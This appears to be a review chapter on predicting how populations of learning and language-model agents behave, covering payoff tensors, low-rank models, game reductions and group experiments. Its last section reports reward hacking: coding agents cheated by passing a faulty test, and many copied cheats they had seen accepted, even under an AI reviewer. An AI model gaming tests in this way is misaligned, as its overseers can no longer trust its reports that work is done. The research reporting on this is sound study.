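When all the learners adjusted at the same rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs close to zero. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, nearly all the learners moved toward a generous form of tit-for-tat that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs were close to 0.5, nearly the best possible. Both cases had the same game and the same distribution of starting strategies, so no one could have predicted which outcome would occur from a payoff table for those strategies, however accurate.

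Wolfe and Plotkin trace the difference to the slow learners. In both populations, forgiveness collapses early and the fast learners lose much of their reciprocity. Slow learners that began with high reciprocity still have it when forgiveness reaches its minimum. This matters because cooperating more raises a player's payoff only against an opponent whose reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than 0.5, the ratio of the cost to the benefit. If enough such opponents remain, everyone else gains by becoming more reciprocal too.

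A population with uniform learning rates also reached cooperation when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to the updates, but variation in the rates made cooperation more robust. When they disturbed cooperative populations in 500 simulations of each type, the populations with varied rates always recovered and those with uniform rates never did.

The study also contains a good example of low rank saving computation. Let r_i be agent i's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. The effect of agent j on agent i's learning contains the factor

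1/(1 − r_i r_j)² = 1 + 2 r_i r_j + 3 r_i² r_j² + ….

Each term multiplies something about i by something about j, so the total effect of the population can be calculated from the averages of r_j, r_j² and a few similar quantities. With N agents and K terms, the work per step grows with NK instead of N². Wolfe and Plotkin describe a version of this shortcut for a follow-up run, in which 125 weighted agents represented the 2,500 for another ten billion steps. A few terms are enough when the agents are similar, and when too many were needed, the program went back to calculating every pair directly. The population kept moving slowly toward generous tit-for-tat.

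### Predicting the response to new payoffs

Payoffs can also change while the agents' way of responding stays the same, for instance when a platform changes how it rewards videos. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, try to predict how a population will respond to new payoffs from how it responded to old ones. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = R(x) v(x),

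where v(x) lists the payoffs when the population's mix is x, and the matrix R(x) describes how the population turns payoffs into movement. In replicator dynamics, R has x_i(1 − x_i) on its diagonal and −x_i x_j elsewhere. Wang and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate R from past changes in the population, then combine it with the new payoffs.

The method assumes that R stays the same when the payoffs change and that no strategy disappears. The error bound also requires past payoffs to have varied in enough ways. For example, if two strategies have always had equal payoffs, the data can't show how quickly people would move between them once one became better.

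In simulations, the method had to predict paths under payoffs that were not in its training data. In one test, it was trained on rock-paper-scissors and then tested on a version with the winner of each matchup reversed. Its typical error in the population shares over the whole path was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the best of six other methods, which also received the payoffs. With four strategies, the errors were 0.02 and 0.09. These games are tiny, and in each test the same response rule generated the training and test data, so the central assumption held by design.

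Wang and colleagues also used data on trending YouTube videos in ten countries, with 15 categories of content. They trained the method on some countries and predicted how the mix of categories changed in the others, where it again had the lowest error. However, they had no record of what creators earned, so they estimated payoffs from viewers' engagement. They also tested the method on new countries rather than new reward rules. The result therefore supports the idea that different populations respond to payoffs in similar ways, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if YouTube changed its rules.

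### Who meets whom, and who else is there

The formulas for Nash equilibrium and replicator dynamics given here assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real agents may mostly deal with others from the same company or platform. Suppose that in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, a share s of each agent's meetings is with its own type and the rest are random. If a share y of the population cooperates, cooperators earn more than defectors when

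2s > (1 − s)(1 + y).

When meetings are random, s is zero and defection always wins. Once more than half of all meetings are with one's own type, cooperation spreads from any starting mix, even though the payoff table is unchanged. The evaluator can include this sorting by multiplying every entry in the table by 1 − s, then adding to each agent's row s times its original payoff against its own copy. This raises the table's rank by at most one, so the population's behavior still depends on only a few numbers. In a symmetric zero-sum game, sorting affects only how fast the population changes, because copies earn nothing from each other.

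Payoffs that depend on the rest of the population are harder to correct for. In one of the games that Wang and colleagues simulated, players choose routes, and a route gets slower as more people use it. Similarly, a buyer and a seller in a market might agree on one price alone and another when ten rival sellers are also making offers. The table entry for that pair then has no single value, and testing the two agents in isolation measures only one of the possible values.

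## Groups of three or more

When payoffs depend on who else is present, an evaluator needs a payoff tensor, a table with one index for each seat in the group. With three seats, entry (i, j, k) is the average payoff to the agent in the first seat when agents i, j and k fill the seats in that order. If the seats have different roles, such as buyer, seller and broker, each seat has its own tensor.

With ten agents and six seats, each payoff tensor has 10⁶ entries. If all the seats are alike, the order of an agent's companions doesn't matter, which leaves 20,020 distinct payoffs. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) works with a tensor of this kind for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. The paper looks for an equilibrium in which every seat uses the same mix of agents, because otherwise each seat could rank the agents differently.

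### Sums of pairs and sums of products

One way to simplify a tensor is to assume that an agent's payoff is a sum of effects between pairs. Feige and Talgam (2010), in *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium*, describe such a polymatrix game as a collection of two-player games. Each player uses the same strategy in all its games and adds up what it earns. For the first of three seats,

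T_ijk = M_ij + N_ik,

where M and N are ordinary payoff matrices. For example, suppose three agents can each pay $1 into a fund that doubles the money and splits it equally. Every dollar paid in adds 67 cents to each agent's payoff, whoever else pays, so pair effects describe the game exactly.

Another way is to write the tensor as a sum of a few products, with one factor per seat:

T_ijk = a_i1 b_j1 c_k1 + a_i2 b_j2 c_k2 + ….

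This is the CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition, and the smallest number of products that reproduces the tensor is its rank. With two seats, it is the ordinary rank of a matrix. The Tucker decomposition also gives each agent a few numbers per seat, but it allows any component of one seat to combine with any component of another:

T_ijk = Σ G_pqr a_ip b_jq c_kr,

where the sum runs over p, q and r. The weights G form a small tensor called the core. CP is the special case in which a weight is zero unless p, q and r are equal.

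Both simplifications help predict how a population changes. With pair effects, six identical seats and random meetings, agent i earns 5(Mx)_i on average. Under replicator dynamics, the population then follows the same path as if the agents met in pairs, but five times as fast. With a sum of R products, agent i earns a_i1 z_1 + … + a_iR z_R, where each z is a product of population averages, so tracking R quantities over time is enough, however many agents there are.

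### A group effect that no pair shows

Suppose three agents pass a yes-or-no message down a line. Faithful agents repeat what they hear and contrary agents reverse it. Give each faithful agent a sign of +1 and each contrary agent a sign of −1. The group earns 1 if the message arrives intact and −1 if it arrives reversed. Two reversals cancel out, so the payoff is the product of the signs:

T_ijk = s_i s_j s_k.

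This tensor has rank one, the lowest possible for a tensor that isn't all zeros. But an evaluator who wants to test pairs has to add a third agent. If the evaluator draws that agent at random from a population that is half faithful and half contrary, every pair's payoff averages zero.

| First two agents | Faithful third agent | Contrary third agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faithful | 1 | −1 | 0 |
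| One of each | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both contrary | 1 | −1 | 0 |

More runs would only confirm the zeros in the pair table. But a single run with two agents of known sign is enough to determine a new agent's sign, and therefore its results in every group. Always using the same third agent doesn't fix the pair table either, because two contrary agents look like an ideal pair when the third agent is faithful but fail every time it is contrary.

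In larger groups, the effect can nearly disappear even when the population is unbalanced. If 60% of agents are faithful, the average sign is 0.2. A pair in a line of three then shows an effect of 0.2, but a pair in a line of six shows only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. It would take about 390,000 runs just to bring the standard error down to that size.

Payoffs can also be sums of pair effects without having low tensor rank. Suppose an agent earns one point for each companion that is a copy of itself. For ten agents, a ten-by-ten table of pair effects describes this game, but the payoff tensor has rank at least ten because no agent's payoffs are a weighted sum of the others'. Low tensor rank and pair effects are therefore separate assumptions, and an evaluator needs separate evidence for each.

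Many group tasks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the fund pays out only if all three agents contribute, and half of all agents do. For an agent that contributes, the best pair model predicts a 75% chance of a payout when the other two both contribute, 25% when one does, and −25% when neither does. The true figures are 100%, 0% and 0%. The model captures the benefit of having more contributors, but each prediction is off by 25 percentage points.

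In theory, pairwise payoffs can represent any game among three or more players, but only with extra players. Feige and Talgam add artificial players whose equilibrium behavior multiplies the real players' action probabilities, and they use pairwise payoffs to pass on the products. An approximate equilibrium of the new game gives an approximate equilibrium of the original. The construction doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because it requires the full payoff table.

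### What the evaluator still has to test

The table below shows how many numbers each description needs for one seat's payoffs when there are ten agents and six seats. If the seats are alike, the five companions share one set of numbers.

| Description | Different seats | Identical seats |
|---|---|---|
| Full tensor | 1,000,000 | 20,020 |
| Effects among up to three agents | 10,000 | 550 |
| Tucker, three components per seat | 909 | 123 |
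| Pair effects | 500 | 100 |
| CP, rank three | 180 | 60 |

The CP model has three numbers for each of ten agents in each of six seats, or 180 in total. Fifteen of them are redundant, because doubling one factor and halving another leaves a product unchanged, so the evaluator needs at least 165 line-ups even without noise. The Tucker model adds a core of 3⁶ = 729 weights, and the core grows exponentially with the number of seats.

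Each agent must also appear in each seat with at least three different sets of companions. If the companions' numbers are known, each result gives one linear equation for the agent's three numbers in that seat. An eleventh agent would create 771,561 new line-ups, but 18 well-chosen tests could be enough to predict the rest. As with anchor opponents, the companions must differ enough from test to test, and noise increases the number of tests needed.

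### Why tensor rank is hard to find

The singular value decomposition gives a matrix's rank and its best approximation at each lower rank, but tensors have no equivalent. Computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast for all tensors. The rank can also exceed the number of agents. A tensor for ten agents in three seats has 1,000 entries, but each product in a decomposition has only 28 free numbers, so most tensors of this size have rank at least 36.

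Sometimes there isn't even a best approximation. Suppose a team's payoff is the sum of its three members' skills, s_i + s_j + s_k. The members don't interact at all, yet the tensor has rank three if skills differ. Two products can get as close to it as one likes:

[(1 + εs_i)(1 + εs_j)(1 + εs_k) − 1] / ε.

For skills of 1, 2 and 3, this gives 6.11 when ε is 0.01 and 6.01 when ε is 0.001, but never exactly 6. The two products also grow as the approximation improves. At ε = 0.001 the formula subtracts 1,000 from 1,006, so a small relative error in either number would cause a large error in the prediction. A program searching for the best pair of products would keep making them larger. An evaluator can avoid this problem by subtracting each agent's average effect before fitting products to what remains.

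The number of Tucker components is easier to find than the CP rank. The evaluator rearranges the tensor into a matrix with a row for each agent in one seat and a column for each combination of agents in the other seats. The rank of that matrix is the number of components the seat needs, and the CP rank is at least as large. But for ten agents in six seats the matrix has 100,000 columns, so this works only if the evaluator can measure or estimate all of them.

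### How many agents interact at once

In *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024) define another kind of rank. A payoff has interaction rank K if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the agent itself and at most K − 1 others. If K is 1, the other agents don't affect the payoff. Polymatrix games have K = 2. The line of three agents passing a message has interaction rank 3, although its tensor rank is 1.

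Interaction rank should be low among similar agents if payoffs are smooth. When companions' behavior varies only slightly, a first-order approximation of the payoffs is accurate, and it contains only pair effects. Larger differences in behavior require terms that involve more agents. This argument doesn't apply to the message game, where replacing one agent reverses the result.

Low interaction rank makes predictions more reliable when the mix of agents changes. Suppose an evaluator fits a model to records of past groups, and some agents later become up to C times as common in their seats. With N seats, the mean squared error of an unrestricted model can grow by a factor of about C^N. If the true payoffs and the model both have interaction rank K, Zhan and colleagues prove that the factor is at most a constant times

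(2(N − 1))^(2(K − 1)) C^K.

With 50 seats, C = 2 and pair effects, this reduces the factor from about 10¹⁵ to about 38,000, ignoring the constant. With six seats, the same formula gives 400, which is worse than the unrestricted factor of 64. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for large groups or large changes in the population.

Zhan and colleagues use this result to learn approximate equilibria from recorded play. The data their method needs grows exponentially with K instead of N, but it is still large. In their most general result for pair effects, halving the amount an agent could gain by deviating takes 256 times as much data.

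They also ran an experiment with 50 agents that each chose a number between −1 and 1. An agent's payoff was its own number times the sum of everyone's numbers, divided by √50, plus noise. One neural network predicted payoffs from all the choices together, a second added up pair effects, and a third used only the agent's own choice. The pairwise network led to the smallest gains from deviating, by a clear margin, and the network that ignored the other agents did worst. The true payoffs contained only pair effects, so the experiment shows that matching the network's structure to the payoffs helps when the payoffs have such a structure.

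### Replacing many players with a few

Markets and auctions often have too many participants for any of these tables. Player reduction approximates a game that has many players in identical roles with a game that has fewer players. The smaller game's payoffs come from selected simulations of the large one. The method relies on payoffs changing smoothly with the number of agents that use each strategy.

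*Approximate Strategic Reasoning Through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games* introduced the version in which each player in the small game represents an equal number of agents. Suppose five players represent 25 traders, and two choose strategy 1, one chooses strategy 2 and two choose strategy 3. The analyst then simulates 10, 5 and 10 traders using those strategies. The weakness is that five traders switch strategy whenever one player does, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends on whether any one trader could gain by switching alone.

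Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, illustrate the problem using a game in which agents pay to create links in a network. If nobody has links, a single agent may gain nothing by creating some, but a block of agents could build a network worth its cost. Having no links would therefore be an equilibrium of the large game but not of the small one.

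In their deviation-preserving reduction, each player counts itself as one trader and each of the other four players as six. For a player using strategy 1 in the example, the analyst simulates 7, 6 and 12 traders. The study of 25 traders mentioned earlier therefore needed 7,150 line-ups, whereas equal blocks would have needed 2,002. In return, the analyst can use the small game to identify exactly which strategies are equilibria when everyone uses them. In tests on several classes of random games, the new reduction approximated the equilibria of the full game better than earlier methods.

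Wellman and colleagues report a larger application, in which Brinkman used four or six players to approximate financial markets with up to 216 agents. The resulting errors were small compared with the markets' inherent variability. But Wellman and colleagues warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

The message game is such a case. With 25 agents in the line, the small game adds the other agents in blocks of six, and the reversals within each block cancel out. Faithful agents therefore always seem to earn 1 and contrary agents −1. In the real game, both types earn zero on average if their companions are an even mix of the two.

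### Finding out who affects whom

A group may also have a structure that nobody knows in advance. Li and Wellman (2020), in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, try to discover it from simulations. Their K-Roles algorithm assigns agents that would earn similar amounts from each option to the same role and treats them as interchangeable. It then fits a payoff model, solves for an equilibrium, runs more simulations near that equilibrium and repeats. In a game with 300 agents and three hidden roles, it recovered the roles within a few rounds and found better solutions than an earlier clustering method. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, take a related approach when the roles are already known. They train neural networks on a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes to predict what each option would earn against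 a given mix.

The other algorithm from Li and Wellman, G3L, looks for a network in which each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbors. It adds or removes one neighbor at a time, choosing the change that most improves the predictions. Li and Wellman tested it on a voting game in which voters like to agree with their neighbors but also have favorite parties. With 100 voters and two parties there are about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, and the algorithm used 1,000 of them. The table compares G3L with a simpler method that lets one voter at a time switch to its best option.

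| Voters | Parties | Most a voter could gain by switching, G3L | Most a voter could gain, simpler method | Average share of each voter's links found by G3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.165 | 0.315 | 91% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 70% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.661 | 92% |

G3L found fewer links with three parties partly because Li and Wellman limited neighborhoods to four agents to keep the computation manageable, while voters had five neighbors on average.

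The voting game has many players, but its payoffs are sums of pair effects, because a voter earns a fixed amount for each neighbor that votes the same way. The results therefore show that G3L can find sparse links, but not that it can find higher-order interactions. In the message game with a balanced population, adding any one neighbor to the model does not improve it, so a search that adds neighbors one at a time cannot tell which to add.

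### Language-model scores as a tensor

Leaderboards for language models use tensors in a different sense. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, give each model a score for every task category and, if the data allow, for every language or group of users. The probability that users prefer model a to model b in context u is

σ(T_au − T_bu).

They assume that the scores, which are indexed by model, task and context, have a low-rank Tucker decomposition, so votes on one kind of task help to estimate scores on others. Each vote compares only two models, and neither model's score depends on its opponent. Within any one context this is the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent cycles or effects among three agents.

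The votes are also uneven, since popular models appear more often and users ask about some subjects more than others. Giving rare comparisons more weight can help, but it also magnifies their noise. Li and colleagues got better results by starting with a low-rank fit and correcting it with votes held out from that fit, accounting for how informative each kind of comparison is.

They tested the approach on 81,150 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 30 models and ten task categories. The largest category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest. They first fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each category. The resulting table of scores could have a rank of at most ten, and three components accounted for about 95% of its sum of squares.

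They then repeatedly drew smaller samples and compared separate fits with their low-rank method. Estimates from the separate fits varied 1.24 times as much from sample to sample as those from the low-rank method when they used 20% of the votes, and 5.5 times as much when they used 2%, or 1,623 votes. The low-rank method therefore helps most when votes are scarce. But this table and those in the simulations had only two indices, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on a tensor with three or more.

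### A design for an evaluator

Suppose fifty agents will work in groups of three with identical seats, and several copies of an agent may join the same group. There are 22,100 possible line-ups, of which 19,600 contain three different agents. The evaluator can start with the other 2,500. If only pair effects matter, agent i's payoff with companions j and k is the average of its payoffs with two copies of each:

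T_ijk = (T_ijj + T_ikk) / 2.

The payoffs from the 2,500 line-ups then predict those from all the rest, and matrix completion may further reduce the number needed. Testing agents in pairs is not a substitute, because a negotiation between two agents may be a different game from one among three.

The next step is to test groups of three different agents. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and each line-up gets 100 runs, the difference between a measured and a predicted payoff has a standard error of at most about 0.06, so an error of 0.3 would be a clear failure of the pair model. Smaller group effects may show up in the average squared error over many line-ups, which should be no more than about 0.004 if only pair effects matter. In the message game, the pair model predicts the opposite of the true result whenever the two companions have different signs, so a few tests would show that the model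 fails.

As with pairs, random held-out tests are not enough. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) shows how much they can understate a model's error. Suppose two agents each take a certain action in a share p of past games, independently of each other, and the payoff changes by c when both take it. A model that omits this effect has a mean squared error of c²p² on those games. If one of the agents starts taking the action every time, the error rises to c²p, which is ten times as large when p = 0.1.

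If an agent has never taken a particular action, it may be impossible to determine from the records what would happen if it did. In one example, two games produce identical records, but switching actions would raise a player's payoff from 0.40 to 0.50 in one game and to 0.55 in the other, so no analysis of the records can determine which game produced them.

Wang and colleagues fit models of different interaction ranks and compute an equilibrium for each. They test every model on the groups that would form if agents played a mix of past behavior and any of these equilibria, or if one agent deviated. They then choose the lowest-rank model that performs about as well on those groups as the best model does. The method gives no answer if the records don't cover those groups well enough.

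In simulated three-player games with only pair effects, testing the right groups made no difference compared with ordinary held-out tests. In games with three-way effects, it reduced the average incentive to deviate slightly, by about 0.005 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. When the method could choose only between models of rank one and two, the reduction was about 0.014, but the results were worse in about a quarter of the games, so these tests don't guarantee a better choice of model.

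An evaluator who can run new tests has an easier task than one who has only records. If the pair model's equilibrium uses four of the fifty agents, 280 groups of three different agents include at least two of those four. Together with the first 2,500 line-ups, these 280 cover every group that could form at the equilibrium or after one agent deviates from it.

When the pair model fails, the evaluator can use its errors to decide what to add. If most failures involve one agent, such as a mediator that changes how the others bargain, the evaluator can add three-way terms for the 1,176 groups of three different agents that include it and keep the pair model for the rest. If the failures are spread across many agents, the evaluator can fit a few products to the errors and check them on new groups. If those predictions also fail, the evaluator can only test the groups that people plan to use.

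Groups of six need their own held-out tests, even if the model predicts every group of three correctly. An effect among four agents can average out in every group of three, just as the effect among three message-passing agents averages out in every pair.

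## What tests on populations of language-model agents have found

Several studies have measured language-model agents in one setting and compared the results with their behavior in larger or more varied groups. None of them tried to predict a group's behavior from a full payoff matrix of isolated pairs, so none directly tests low-rank evaluation. But they provide evidence about whether a few numbers can describe a group, and about when measurements from a small test stop applying.

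### Forecasting opinions in a group

The opinion model of El and colleagues is the most detailed of these descriptions. Each agent holds one of two opinions, written +1 and −1, and exchanges messages with contacts labeled friendly or unfriendly. The probability that agent i holds opinion +1 in the next round is

σ(a F_i + b U_i + g_i),

where F_i is the sum of its friendly contacts' current opinions, U_i is the same sum for unfriendly contacts, and g_i is the agent's own leaning. For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics questions, a was 3.03 and b was 0.18, so friendly contacts had far more influence. Only a and b describe the interaction. The leanings require many more fitted weights, which convert numerical summaries of the agent's persona and the question into g_i.

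El and colleagues started the model from the agents' first opinions and ran it for eight rounds on questions and random networks they hadn't used to fit it. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler rules. The percentages give equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that didn't.

| Model and type of question | Nobody changes opinion | Only the group's average opinion matters | Full model |
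|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 64% | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 55% | 56% | 66% |
| Gemma 3n, political | 59% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 62% | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, political | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 62% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 57% | 61% | 61% |

Knowing who talks to whom helped a great deal for GPT-4o-mini but added almost nothing for Gemma 3n, or for Llama 3.1 on mathematics. Predictions one round ahead were easier, with accuracies of 75% to 86%.

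The model also reproduced how often groups converged, stayed split or switched sides, with an average error of three to five percentage points per outcome. Predicting a particular group's outcome is harder, because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently. In a mixed community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the eight-round accuracy was 70% for political statements and 67% for mathematics.

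*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models an agent's probability of adopting an opinion as an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, one for the pull of the majority and one for a bias toward one of the opinions. The paper tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The curve stayed S-shaped at every size, but in larger groups the majority's pull was usually as strong or stronger and the bias was usually weaker. An evaluator who fitted the curve to a group of 20 and applied it to a group of 500 would therefore tend to underestimate how closely agents follow the majority.

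Like El and colleagues' parameters, these two numbers come from agents that were already in groups, not from tests of pairs.

### Ratings, hidden traits and behavior during a match

In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) came closer to testing how many numbers it takes to describe an agent. They ran 928 games among eight models, from Mistral Small 3 to GPT-5, with two to five players per game. The five types of game included forming coalitions, sharing a fishery and a last-player-standing contest. In every round, the agents exchanged messages, predicted one another's moves and then acted.

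Shoresh and colleagues then tried to predict which of two models would score higher. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating per model | 0.67 |
| One rating per model, adjusted for each type of game | 0.69 |
| Up to seven hidden traits per model | 0.67–0.70 |
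| Behavior in the match, weighted the same way in every game | 0.75 |
| Behavior in the match, weighted separately for each game | 0.82 |

One rating did nearly as well as seven traits, which suggests that adding more traits of this kind would help little. The result doesn't rule out the disc games described earlier, because the seven-trait model can't represent cycles. Within any one game, it reduces to a difference between two weighted totals, as in Elo.

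The figure of 0.82 is for explaining matches that have already been played, since all the measures come from the match whose result they predict. They include how accurately an agent predicted others' moves and how strongly its messages influenced them, as judged by another language model. The weights carried over to models that Shoresh and colleagues had left out of the fitting, but forecasting a new match would require knowing beforehand how the agents will behave in it. A model's measures in one type of game had an average correlation of only 0.27 with its measures in another.

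### From short games to team projects

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) examined whether a model's behavior in quick games predicts how well teams of its copies do on a longer task. The study covered 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and used six games about effort, shared resources and public goods. Ten copies of a model played each game in two groups of five, and the model's average choices gave it a profile of six numbers. Copies of the same model then formed four teams of two or three. Working within a shared budget, each team analyzed an artificial dataset and wrote a scientific report. Playing all six games once typically took 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one report.

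The clearest link involved a game in which players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, and everyone fails if either group produces too little. Models that drew more from the pool wrote less accurate, lower-quality and less complete reports. Completeness, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.23 lower for each standard deviation increase in the amount drawn.

Other parts of the profile are harder to interpret. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with a 0.65 rise in quality, but taking more when the game added penalties was associated with a 0.52 drop. Large opposite effects from two such similar games often mean that a regression can't separate their effects. The regression treats 3,473 test conditions as independent, although the profiles vary only across 41 models, so its margins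 of error are probably too small. Fitting it to some model families and predicting the others would be a better test. Both halves of the study used copies of one model at a time, so the profiles provide no evidence about mixed teams.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) profiled entries in the Melting Pot contest, which tests cooperation in simulated two-dimensional worlds. The entries were learned or hand-written policies that did not use language models. Tešić and colleagues estimated the probability that an entry had each of seven abilities, such as reciprocity and following conventions, plus a base rate of success for scenarios that don't require a given ability. The predicted score is the product of the seven resulting numbers.

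For most entries, the entry's profile predicted held-out scores better than its average score did. Several profiles explained little of the variation, so Tešić and colleagues analyzed only those that explained more than a quarter of it. Each of the 51 scenarios supplied up to 16 scores, and the study split individual scores, rather than whole scenarios, between fitting and testing. Most test scores therefore came from scenarios also used in fitting, so the results are weak evidence of how well the profiles predict scores in new scenarios.

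The profiles showed, as the total scores could not, that high-scoring entries stood out mainly where the seven abilities weren't needed. The contest's winner used rules written by hand for particular worlds. A high score in the contest was therefore poor evidence that an agent would cooperate.

### Cooperation with copies and with others

A model that cooperates with copies of itself may be following a fixed habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in 3,950 games about a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, half of what each player starts with, so if p is below one half, the group does better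 on average when nobody contributes.

The table shows how groups of six copies played. The first column of figures covers 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Groups that reached the target | Units per player at zero risk | Units per player at 10% and 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 19.9 |
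| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 35.1 |

Success rates alone are misleading. Gemini and Grok players always reached the target, but Gemini players kept 20 units on average and Grok players only 5, because Grok players kept contributing after the target had been met. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, which could only cost them money.

Huynh and colleagues then placed each model with five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the group could not reach the target, so any units the model contributed were wasted. GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed 8.5 units, and Qwen3-235B contributed about 30, far more than it did among copies of itself. Nobody could have predicted these contributions from the results for groups of copies.

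Each model's contribution and the game's target were enough to predict the usual outcome for three kinds of mixed group, although the success rates of groups of copies were not. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player should contribute 5 × 20.0 + 18.4 = 118.4 units, just short of the target, and such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Five Claude players and one Qwen player should contribute 122.9 units, and five Qwen players and one Grok player should contribute 127.1. Both of these kinds of group usually succeeded.

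The calculation is worse at predicting who gains. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units instead of about 20, because it gave less when others gave too much.

Population size also changed which model spread. Suppose p is 0.9 and five players contribute 20 units each while one contributes 18, so the group misses the target. The low contributor's expected payoff is 10% of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, and the others' is 2. In a group where everyone contributes 20, each player keeps 20. The low contributor therefore does slightly better than the rest of its group but far worse than players in groups that meet the target.

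Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy models that earn more. With six agents, all at one table, agents could compare themselves only with their tablemates, and selection favored Qwen. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random. With 30 agents spread over random tables, selection favored Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at seven or eight agents. These results held when the researchers resampled the games, but changed when selection was weak or when they removed one of the models.

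### Lasting partners and changing partners

Results in a two-firm market can also depend on how many agents take turns in it. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) had four agents set prices in two-firm markets. Some agents kept the same rival for 8,000 rounds, while others changed rivals at random. In the main experiment, a simple Q-learning table set the prices, although each agent also had a small language model attached.

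Keeping the same rival raised average profits by 0.27 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35) on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Profits rose even when agents couldn't see their rival's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. One possible explanation is that when one agent's experiment with a high price pays off, its rival also earns more in that round, whatever price the rival chose. If the two agents stay paired for many rounds, their estimates of what their prices will earn can rise together, without either agent reacting to the other. About half the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from this explanation were in the right direction.

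They repeated the test with a plain Q-learning program and different numbers of agents. The effect was 0.36 with four agents and 0.40 with eight, but −0.03 with two, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two-agent case is a control, because a rematched agent gets its old partner back. An evaluation that tests an isolated pair is also testing lasting partners, so it would overestimate the profits of the same programs on a platform that keeps rotating them.

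Some language models that set prices themselves also earned more when they kept the same rival. When the prompt left out the rival's price, Qwen2.5 7B's profits were 0.38 higher with a lasting rival than with changing ones, and 0.44 higher in a repeat. Part of this gap arose because agents that changed rivals saw a history that mixed several of them. When Arslan and colleagues showed these agents only earlier rounds with their current rival, the gap fell to 0.23. Results were inconsistent when the prompt included the rival's price, and Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B showed no effect.

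### Conventions and cheating

Groups of language models can also develop preferences that their members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups playing the word-matching game described earlier could settle on a shared word, and that they favored certain words even when single agents had no preference. Flint and colleagues extended this work to 11 pairs of words and four models. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that individual agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. The four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for the words "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

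A stronger example comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments on cheating with about 20,000 coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

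Models responded very differently to the same example. Before seeing a cheat, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, a difference that could be due to chance. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, but only 58% of Terra agents did. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Testing agents only with an empty record would have missed most of these differences.

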